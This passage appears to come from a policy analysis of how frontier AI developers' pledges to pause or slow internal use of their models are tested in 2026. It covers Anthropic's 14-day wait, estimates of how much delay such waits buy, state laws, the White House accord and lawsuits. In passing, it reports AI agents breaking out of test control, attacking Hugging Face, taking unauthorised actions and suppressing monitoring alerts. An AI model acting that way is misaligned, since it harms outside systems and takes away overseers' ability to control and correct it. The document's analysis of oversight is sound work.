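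Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to widen. Releasing a model takes filters, customer interfaces, legal work and agreements with cloud companies, all of which distract from research. As progress speeds up, the same delay in months also means a larger difference in ability. In a leaked letter that Patel cites, the investment firm Situational Awareness estimates that Anthropic accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026, and that more than 70 per cent of the company's computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. If these investor estimates are roughly right, a pledge about release does not cover a large and growing part of what Anthropic does with its models.

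### Where each framework's duties begin

OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level applies to development, so it covers a model that nobody outside the company has used. At the level below, where a model helps each researcher about as much as a skilled mid-career engineer would, the framework requires only stronger security. OpenAI could therefore automate a good deal of its research before the framework restricted how it used the model.

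Google DeepMind's duties can begin before a model is released, because its safety review comes before large-scale internal use. But the company decides what counts as large-scale and has not promised to stop if the review goes badly.

Anthropic's 2023 pledge was broader than either because it covered scaling, which included better algorithms. The current policy can still require the company to delay development, but only in the two competitive situations described earlier. Otherwise, the company's main duty regarding internal use is to report on it.

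Meta's February 2025 framework limited internal access to a core research team if a model significantly helped with a cyberattack or a chemical or biological weapon. But neither this framework nor xAI's had a threshold for AI research, so either company could have immediately used a model that was excellent at AI research, and otherwise harmless, to develop its successor.

### What the law asks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers internal use. A large developer must publish how it reviews risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also explain how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks.

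The public cannot obtain those summaries through a records request, and the law does not forbid any internal use. Faster AI research does not in itself count as a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by possible results such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model escaping its developer's control is one example of such an incident. A company whose research had doubled in speed would have to mention this only if it thought the speed could lead to such harm.

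The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, comes closer to a conditional pause. Signatories promise to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, and to continue developing, selling or using it only if they judge those risks acceptable. The code lists automating AI research among the model abilities they should consider. However, the companies write their own criteria for what is acceptable, and they don't have to submit their full report on a model until they put it on the market.

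The code also exists to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which mainly covers models on the European market. A recital, which guides how courts read the Act, exempts a model that its developer uses purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others. A company that built a model only to speed up its own research could argue that the Act did not apply, though regulators might answer that the research was essential to its products.

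Amodei wants American law to go further by making companies assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and by letting the government block either step. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports both ideas in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland expects arguments over individual decisions because the science of assessing these risks is immature, but would still rather have the government decide than the companies.

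### Anthropic's 14-day promise

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic became the first of these developers to make a promise specifically about internal use. It promised that after training any model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research "aimed at improving the capabilities" of later models. Anthropic also announced a delay in training its next model, and called the waiting period an experiment. Amodei described it as a small first step toward a speed limit, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

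Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen substantially. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors. It also reports that Anthropic may increase the number of days over time.

The promise does not name anyone outside Anthropic to judge which models advance the frontier, or make clear whether the frontier is Anthropic's own or the whole industry's. A new model that only matched OpenAI's best might still be much better than Anthropic's previous one, and would then speed up Anthropic's research. The company could also divide one large improvement into several updates, none of which seemed to advance the frontier. Four updates that each sped up research by less than 5 per cent could together speed it up by 20 per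 cent.

It is also unclear when the period covered by the promise starts. The promise covers the days after training, but reinforcement learning can go on for a long time, and developers save copies of a model during training. A researcher could use one of those copies a week before training finished without obviously breaking the promise.

The hardest question is probably what counts as capabilities research. Parekh notes that work on safety and security may use the new model immediately. If the model finds a fault in Anthropic's training code during a security check, fixing it may also make the next model better. Whether the promise covers that fix depends on what the researcher intended, because it applies to research "aimed at" better capabilities. The promise also leaves unclear whether the new model may write or grade training exercises for its successor.

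*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes a lag from a freeze. Under a lag, a company can use a model for AI research only once the model reaches a certain age, so older models stay in use and every model eventually becomes available. A freeze would be a pause pledge for internal use, because the company could not use any model above a chosen level of ability for AI research.

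This promise is easier to check than most. To check the waiting period, an evaluator needs to know when training ended and what the model did over the next two weeks. By contrast, METR spent eleven weeks trying to find out whether research had doubled in speed and still could not be sure. The embedded evaluators now working at Anthropic could check the waiting period.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes the records that such a check would need. Companies would log the computing time, type of work, user and model for every job on their chips. A research job that used the new model on its fifth day would then stand out, unless someone had labelled it as safety work. Dean and Larsen do not think a simple log would be reliable if a company were determined to cheat, but they estimate that further measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

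### How much time the wait buys

A 14-day wait does not stop research for 14 days. Suppose the new model makes research 1.2 times as fast as its predecessor, which stays in use. In 14 days the older model achieves what the new one would have achieved in 14 / 1.2, or about 11.7 days, so the wait costs about 2.3 days of progress. In general, if the new model makes research s times as fast and the company waits D days, the loss is

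D × (1 − 1/s).

A 90-day wait would set progress back by 15 days. The speedup of 1.2 per step is an assumption, but a reasonable one. Three such steps multiply to about 1.7, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from METR's findings that AI now speeds up progress at Anthropic by that factor.

Häggström's count of 84 days for six generations of models is deliberately generous. It assumes that research stops completely during each wait, with older models making no progress and leaving no ideas for the new model to use afterwards. It also assumes that people will still be able to stop AI until the sixth generation, which Häggström suspects is a gross overestimate. If research continued with the older models and each new one was 1.2 times as fast, the six waits would delay research by only 14 days.

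The delay grows with the speed-up in research. Suppose that models improve continuously and the company always does its research with a model D days old. If research is S times as fast at the end of the period as at the start, the total delay is roughly D × ln S. With a fourteenfold speed-up, a 14-day wait would cause a total delay of about 37 days.

Gould and Bostock (2026) obtained the same result from a much more detailed model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. The table compares the estimates.

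| Estimate | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| One new model, 1.2 times as fast | 2.3 days | 15 days, for a 90-day wait |
| Six such models | 14 days | 90 days, for a 90-day wait |
| Lifland: full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| Lifland: AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days |
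| Gould and Bostock: superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| Häggström: six complete stops | 84 days | Not estimated |

Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation. Lifland warns that the figures are very uncertain. For the longer wait, Lifland also assumes that the rule covers every small improvement to a model, but Anthropic's wording probably doesn't cover them all.

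Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Even the 60-day wait would add only about a third of a year. Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15 per cent of a company's computing power from January 2027 would add a full year, though they doubt that this would be enough either. elifland and romeo slightly prefer such a cap to a waiting period but would ideally use both, since the cap slows research immediately and the waiting period matters more later.

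### Whether a small rule can grow

Häggström also argues on moral grounds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that, whatever their competitors do, so Anthropic should not make the longer wait depend on OpenAI. Häggström had compared AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and now likens Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85.

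The best reply is that a small rule outsiders can check may lead to a larger one. Lifland calls the delay from a 14-day rule "non-negligible" and thinks it is good for a company to practise the technique. Staff have to record when a model finishes training, keep it away from certain teams and settle doubtful cases. If they can do this for 14 days, Anthropic can hardly tell lawmakers that 60 days would be unworkable.

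Amodei also describes how one company's practices spread to others. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The RSP spread quickly to other developers, although Anthropic later dropped the part of it that mattered most here.

Lengthening the wait is difficult because each day of waiting will lose more progress as models improve. At present, a 14-day wait may lose Anthropic little more than two days of progress per model. If a new model doubled the speed of research, the same wait would lose seven days, or about 11 if the model made research five times as fast. The company will find it hardest to extend the wait when an extension would do the most good. Competition already makes a longer wait difficult. If Anthropic leads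 its rivals by less than a month, a 90-day wait for a single model could use up half of that lead.

Anthropic could address this by deciding now how the wait will lengthen. It could promise, for example, to wait 30 days once its embedded evaluators estimate that research is moving at three times its old pace, and 60 days at four times. It could apply the rule to any model more capable than the best one its researchers already use, including copies saved during training, and let the evaluators report any breach publicly. Since the wait is such a small burden today, Anthropic could also write it into the RSP and promise a year's notice before shortening it.

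## What companies did after calling for a slowdown

Anthropic announced its waiting period eleven weeks after Amodei urged the whole industry to slow down. Leaders of rival companies agreed with him within hours, and any of them could have slowed down immediately. Their actions that autumn are good evidence of how credible such statements are.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. New York time on Saturday, 12 September 2026. Berkowitz (2026) records the replies in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. An hour after publication, Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

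Amodei set out three steps, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which was to let embedded outside evaluators watch its work. In the second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, partly with government help. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic had therefore made no firm promise to slow its work. Altman promised in a post, reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, but he gave no date. Musk and Hassabis made no promises in the replies that Berkowitz quotes.

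### The challenge to slow down alone

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers and was the White House's "AI czar" until March, answered late that night. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wanted them to stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability and for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Unless they slowed down without waiting for the government, Sacks wrote, people would know that the call had been "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt.

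Antitrust law may forbid the kind of agreement between competitors that Sacks recommended, but each company could still slow down separately. Altman accepted this. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before dealing with safety. Amodei thought competition with China limited how much American companies could slow down, because Chinese developers would pull ahead if the delay exceeded the American lead. In November, he said that lead was rarely more than six to twelve months, which would still leave room for a delay of several weeks.

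Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Anthropic went public in November. OpenAI postponed its own IPO, and Altman said the company could do its safety work better while it was private. By this measure OpenAI gave up more, although Altman had explained the postponement in an interview the day before Amodei's essay appeared.

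### Pauses before the call

OpenAI and Anthropic had both already paused some training that summer, so not everything they did in the autumn was a response to Amodei's essay. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test.

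Starting in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Its product teams paused work on new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

Outsiders learned of Anthropic's pause only at the start of September, but it was probably under way on 14 August. On that day, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company maintained that the safeguards in its risk report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Anthropic may therefore have been acting more cautiously than it sounded.

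Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator who many believe works at OpenAI, hoped that companies would act before an incident next time.

### From September to December

- 29 September: Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model fell short on safety and alignment, including honesty.
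- 5 November: OpenAI introduces GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI's *Safety* news page describes as advancing "the frontier of aligned cybersecurity agents".
- 9 November: Anthropic brings out Claude Mythos 5.2. On the same day OpenAI introduces Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads.
- 17 November: OpenAI brings out GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes its safety tests.
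- 30 November: Anthropic announces that it has delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, has paused the general release of new frontier models, and is moving more than 100 further technical staff to safety and security work.

The first GPT-6 Astra does not belong on this list, because OpenAI had dated its system card 3 September, before the call.

Neither *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) nor *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) mentions a comparable delay at Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta. Those companies may have slowed some work without announcing it, as Anthropic did in the summer, but rivals have no reason to follow a slowdown they don't know about.

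### OpenAI's cancelled launch

OpenAI lost the sales and publicity of an October launch when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Its customers had to wait until 17 November for the next Astra model, 17 to 47 days after the cancelled launch, depending on which day in October the company had planned.

OpenAI also had strong commercial reasons to cancel. Businesses do not want to pay for a model that misleads them about its work, and another public failure so soon after the Hugging Face attack could have cost the company more than a late launch. A company that cared only about profit might have made the same decision. The cancellation is evidence that OpenAI's safety tests can stop a launch, but it is weak evidence of whether the company would hold back a well-behaved model whose capabilities made it dangerous.

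OpenAI kept developing models and had a successor ready seven weeks after news of the cancellation. The reported failures concerned alignment rather than skill at AI research, though a dishonest model would also be hard to trust with research.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay came closer to what Adler and Roon had asked for, since no incident forced it. According to the explanation quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks because it had decided to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

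Amodei anticipated the objection that six weeks is very little, and wrote that the delay is "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead over a rival, and between 12 and 23 per cent of a lead of six to twelve months over a Chinese developer.

However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out that the delay covers only pretraining, not the rest of the company's research and development. Anthropic can therefore keep improving its existing models and its training methods. For example, if research during a six-week delay shortened a twelve-week run to ten weeks, the model would be ready four weeks late instead of six.

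Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. This is consistent with Amodei's claim, which compared Anthropic with its rivals. A company can lose several weeks of its lead without much changing when AI becomes dangerous, especially if its research continues.

Anthropic may not have lost much of its lead, either. One reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that safety problems had slowed OpenAI, its closest rival, by about as much that autumn, so Anthropic could delay a model by six weeks and still be roughly level. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the existing models remained available, so current customers lost nothing.

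Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45 on the day of the announcement, ABC News reports. Based on the valuations that newspapers gave on the first day of trading, this added between about $195 billion and $260 billion to the company's value. The delay may not have caused the rise, since Nolan writes that unconfirmed rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend. But investors evidently did not treat the news as the start of an expensive pause. Anthropic had also sold its new shares eleven days earlier, so the announcement could not reduce the price it got for them.

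Another reader asked whether the delay would have happened anyway. Anthropic might have recently finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to spend the next few weeks on their later training. Others replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay, and that Amodei would not sacrifice the company's credibility for so small a gain. These replies are reasonable but don't settle the question, because Anthropic announced the delay only in the month when the run was due to start. If it had published the start date in October, outsiders could have seen the date slip. The embedded evaluators could still find out whether the company had set aside chips for November and what it used them for instead.

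Moving staff may be the larger sacrifice. In recent months Anthropic had already transferred dozens of people, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models efficiently), to work indefinitely on alignment, security and safeguards. The next group of more than 100 includes several senior leaders of the teams that build its models, whereas the 150 or so engineers it began moving in April had been working on products. A company that only wanted good publicity would be reluctant to give up senior researchers for long. How much their departure slows Anthropic depends on how much of their old work its AI agents can take over, so the sacrifice may shrink as automated research improves.

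Anthropic can reverse all of these steps. Parekh reports that Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments, and that the pause in general releases lasts only until the company's filters against misuse improve. Amodei hopes to formalise the steps over time. For now they are sunk costs of the kind Fearon described, since Anthropic would face no set penalty for abandoning them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that the company sometimes does the right thing despite a short-term disadvantage and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes limit its choices in ways outsiders cannot easily see.

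### Whether a research-automation threshold caused a pause

No developer is publicly known to have paused because its AI met a research-automation threshold in the developer's own policy. The table lists the reasons for the main pauses and delays of 2026.

| Step | What stopped | Stated reason | Did a published policy require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training, and some work on Astra | The Hugging Face attack, and possible Critical hacking abilities | Partly: its framework has a halt at Critical, but OpenAI acted before it was sure |
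| Anthropic, summer | Training of unreleased models | Unauthorised actions in tests | No: a response to incidents |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed safety and alignment tests | Not by its halt clause |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model | A higher standard of security and alignment | No: a voluntary decision |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Filters against misuse needed to improve | No: Amodei lists it as voluntary |

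Anthropic's pretraining delay comes closest to a pause at its research-automation threshold. The company told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, and announced the delay 20 days later. Its RSP did not require a delay, and Amodei presented it as a choice to hold the company to a higher standard. But the delay may well be connected to meeting the threshold, which commits Anthropic to more work on security and alignment. Amodei wants the extra time for the same work.

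OpenAI has not had to keep its promise to halt at automated AI research, since it has used its Critical rating only for hacking. The contents list of the GPT-6.2 system card shows tests for High AI self-improvement, the level below the one that triggers the halt, but none for Critical. For biology, it shows tests for both levels. OpenAI may think its models are too far from Critical self-improvement to need such tests, but it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. If it published tests for the Critical level well before then, outsiders would know what result should make it stop.

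Anthropic could do something similar before January by publishing the security and alignment results it requires before pretraining and letting its embedded evaluators report whether it has achieved them. Everyone would then know if it started without them. If it waited until February to achieve them, the extra weeks would be much better evidence of restraint than the first six weeks.

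## Pressure from employees, customers, investors, governments and courts

Anthropic's RSP would impose no penalty if the company started pretraining its next model in January without the improvements it wants, and OpenAI's framework sets none for ignoring its halt clause. Any penalty for breaking a pledge (P) therefore has to come from people who can hurt the company, such as researchers who resign, customers who leave, investors who sell or officials who sue. But some of these people may also punish a company for pausing, which would make a pledge harder to keep.

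### Employees

Good AI researchers are scarce, and one who resigns can usually get a job at a rival. Researchers also find out long before the public does if their company is breaking a pledge. They therefore have more power over their employer than most employees do.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that companies could be close to automating AI research and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. They did not ask their employers to stop, and the statement contains no threat to resign. Because Amodei signed it himself, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, the statement puts little pressure on him as a chief executive.

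The statement may still have helped companies prepare to coordinate. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Like the stag hunters, rivals who would pause together but not alone need to know that the others are also willing to pause together. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government got involved.

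Jacob Coxon gave up his equity when he resigned from Anthropic in September, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that his stock options would have vested two months later. Someone who was only mildly worried would probably have waited, so his departure is good evidence that he meant what he said. According to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people saw his posts.

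Within days of Coxon's resignation, Amodei called for pacing, and ABC News notes that the industry leaders' agreement also came after the resignation. But Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations also credits the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic report that people had tried to use Claude for research that could help them build biological weapons. Amodei's essay was long and detailed, so he had probably been working on it before Coxon left. The resignation may have affected the call's timing and the attention it received more than its content. Neither of Coxon's former employers adopted a new promise to halt.

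Amodei says that recruits spread Anthropic's practices to its rivals, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, employees can have a steadier influence, improving a company's behaviour without anyone having to quit. But he is describing his own company's success, and the practices that spread this way are the ones recruits like, which may not include a pause that could reduce the value of their shares.

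There is no public record of a walkout or an open letter at Anthropic after it withdrew its pause pledge in February 2026. Several employees defended the change. Staff had been able to discuss the idea for more than a year, so many may have agreed with it. Those who disagreed would have had to leave just as their shares were becoming far more valuable.

OpenAI's staff used their power against the board in November 2023, after the directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned, and he was back within five days of his dismissal. Many employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. They were also reacting to the board's failure to explain much and to fears that the company was about to collapse. Still, a board that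 ordered an expensive pause would have to expect a similar revolt.

Employees can also raise concerns internally, but managers can ignore them. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed safety warnings from inside the company months before its models began hacking outside systems.

Automated research will probably weaken employees' position. Suppose a company has 100 researchers and no AI agents. If ten resign, it loses 10 per cent of its research labour. Now suppose it also gets 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, as OpenAI did in August, and that an agent's workday is worth as much as a person's. The company then has 410 workdays of labour each day. If ten people resign and the agents keep working, it loses only 2.4 per cent. Today the loss would be larger, because agents still need people to direct them. But the threat to resign becomes less serious as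 a company approaches its research-automation threshold.

### Customers and investors

Anthropic lost no visible business by withdrawing its pledge. Its revenue was 45 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, though it might have grown even faster with the pledge in place.

This is not surprising, because a customer who moves to another company's model has to pay for the switch, while everyone shares any safety that results. The other company may not have a pause pledge either. Customers have more reason to react when a model fails them directly, as the model OpenAI cancelled might have.

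Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, suggested to ABC News that people should judge AI companies as they judge airlines, by whether they run on time and avoid crashes. "We don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures," he said. If customers became less tolerant, companies would have a stronger reason to prevent accidents, but they would still have little commercial reason to keep a pledge if breaking it had not yet hurt anyone.

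Investors' reactions are easier to measure but hard to interpret. AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei and his rivals called for a slowdown, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. But Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced its six-week delay. OpenAI does not seem to have expected that postponing its share sale would frighten investors, since Basu reports that it was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion.

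One explanation is that investors fear a short delay at one company much less than an industry-wide slowdown, which would reduce spending on chips and data centres. However, three events are too few to establish this, and rumours of a breakthrough may have lifted Anthropic's shares. Investors have not yet faced a long pause. Martin notes that AI investment could amount to 2.5 per cent of American economic output next year, so a costly decision by these companies would probably affect the entire economy. The government therefore also has a reason to dislike a pause.

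When a company sells shares to the public, American securities law also lets investors sue over a materially false statement in the offering documents, generally without having to prove that the company intended to deceive them. For later statements, they must prove that it acted knowingly or recklessly. In both cases, courts tend to dismiss claims about vague aspirations, so "we would stop" is much safer for a company than a promise with a number and a date.

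This law protects investors' money, which is a poor substitute for protecting the public. Shareholders can use it to punish a broken pledge only if they lose money. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 when it secretly breaks a pledge to pause. If the news comes out and the price rises to $110 because investors are glad the company kept working, shareholders have no damages to claim. If the news comes out after an accident and the price falls to $70, they may be able to recover up to $30 a share.

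Securities law is more useful for finding out whether a threshold has been reached. A company selling shares takes a serious legal risk if it conceals something so important, and this probably encouraged Anthropic to tell investors in November that it had met its threshold. Companies also have a legal incentive to list every conceivable danger, because investors who have read the warnings will find it hard to claim later that they weren't told.

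### What state law adds to a published promise

In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from using models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee development, according to the State Assembly's analysis of the later SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He agreed that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", but wanted rules based on better evidence about what AI systems could do.

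California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in 2025, mostly holds companies to promises they write themselves. A large developer must follow its published safety framework. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about whether it is following the framework, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can seek fines, which go up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, so they can alert the authorities without resigning.

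New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

For the largest developers these sums are tiny. Anthropic, with third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, earned the maximum Californian fine roughly every eight minutes. A hundred such fines would equal about 13 hours of its revenue. The fines matter more because each would be an official finding that a company broke its word, which other plaintiffs, employees and customers could then cite.

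It is also unclear whether SB 53 covers the most important promise here, OpenAI's halt clause. The law requires a framework for catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. If OpenAI ignored the clause, it could argue that the clause was one of those extra practices and that the state could not enforce it.

There has been little visible enforcement so far. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. The California attorney general's office would not tell Fortune whether it was investigating. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Hirst and Hossain) describes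 the office's plans to recruit an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

A law that enforces whatever a company promises also gives the company a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises in its framework to halt at the research-automation threshold, while another promises only to "consider" halting. If both reach the threshold and continue, only the first has broken the law. Its lawyers would have told it to weaken the clause beforehand, which SB 53 allows as long as the company publishes its reasons within 30 days.

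Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge 54 days after SB 53 took effect. The law was probably not the main cause, because staff were discussing the change before the legislature passed the bill. But any developer now thinking about a new pause pledge has to consider that the state might enforce it.

Lawmakers could remove the incentive to leave out a halt clause by requiring every large developer to include one. Companies would then try to influence the wording. Forkast reports that OpenAI has endorsed several Californian safety bills since the Hugging Face attack, including one on AI-driven biological threats, and that its policy chief, Chris Lehane, hopes to make the state's rules the national standard in practice. This support may be sincere, and it is also a sensible way for OpenAI to ensure that it finds the national standard acceptable.

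### The White House accord

The federal government has asked companies for promises instead of passing a law. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (Tom's Hardware, *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*).

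The accord has four layers, none of which requires a company to pause. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Mascellino lists the risks that the first layer covers as cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that access systems in unintended ways. Automated AI research is not on that list, though the general duty to monitor capabilities could include it.

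President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. The accord creates no new legal requirements and, by Mascellino's account, gives no official the job of checking compliance. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

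The strongest arguments for the accord are that it covers training as well as release, and that xAI and Meta, whose own frameworks had no threshold for AI research, have now publicly accepted outside auditors. A board committee that receives an auditor's warning also finds it harder to claim ignorance later. But a company that ignored the accord would risk little except embarrassment and the displeasure of President Trump, who has resisted new safety rules. The accord could gain some legal force indirectly if a state used a company's signature as evidence that the company had misled the public about its safety practices.

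### California's case against OpenAI

California is already making that kind of argument about OpenAI's earlier assurances. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that they had escaped, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

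The complaint's title page cites California's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. These laws are much older than SB 53 and cover more conduct, because they do not depend on what a company chose to put in its safety framework. A state could use them against a company that advertised a pause pledge it did not intend to keep.

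Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices, repay money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million deceived users, one defendant alone would owe $2.5 billion. The court order could matter more than either sum, because a judge who required secure test environments would in effect set conditions for OpenAI's research.

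During the investigation, OpenAI acknowledged to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents, and still refuses to describe all the incidents. Even a company that resists a subpoena may therefore reveal more than it would have volunteered.

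OpenAI replied that it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and been singled out over a problem that every major AI company has found. Its point about disclosure is reasonable. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) notes that Bonta used the company's own reports against it, including a report that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts. If disclosure mainly supplies evidence for lawsuits, companies will publish less. A court could reduce that risk by lowering penalties for companies that disclose problems voluntarily.

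The suit concerns accidents and assurances about security, not a promise to pause, but Bonta cites the race for recursive self-improvement as a reason oversight is essential. He also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who fear an "irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Employees can therefore help a government build a case without threatening to resign. The court may take years to decide whether Bonta is right, and OpenAI expects to have its automated researcher by then.

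### Antitrust law and joint pauses

Courts can also make a pledge harder to keep. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict trade, so rivals who agree to hold back better products could be breaking the law even if their motive is safety. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

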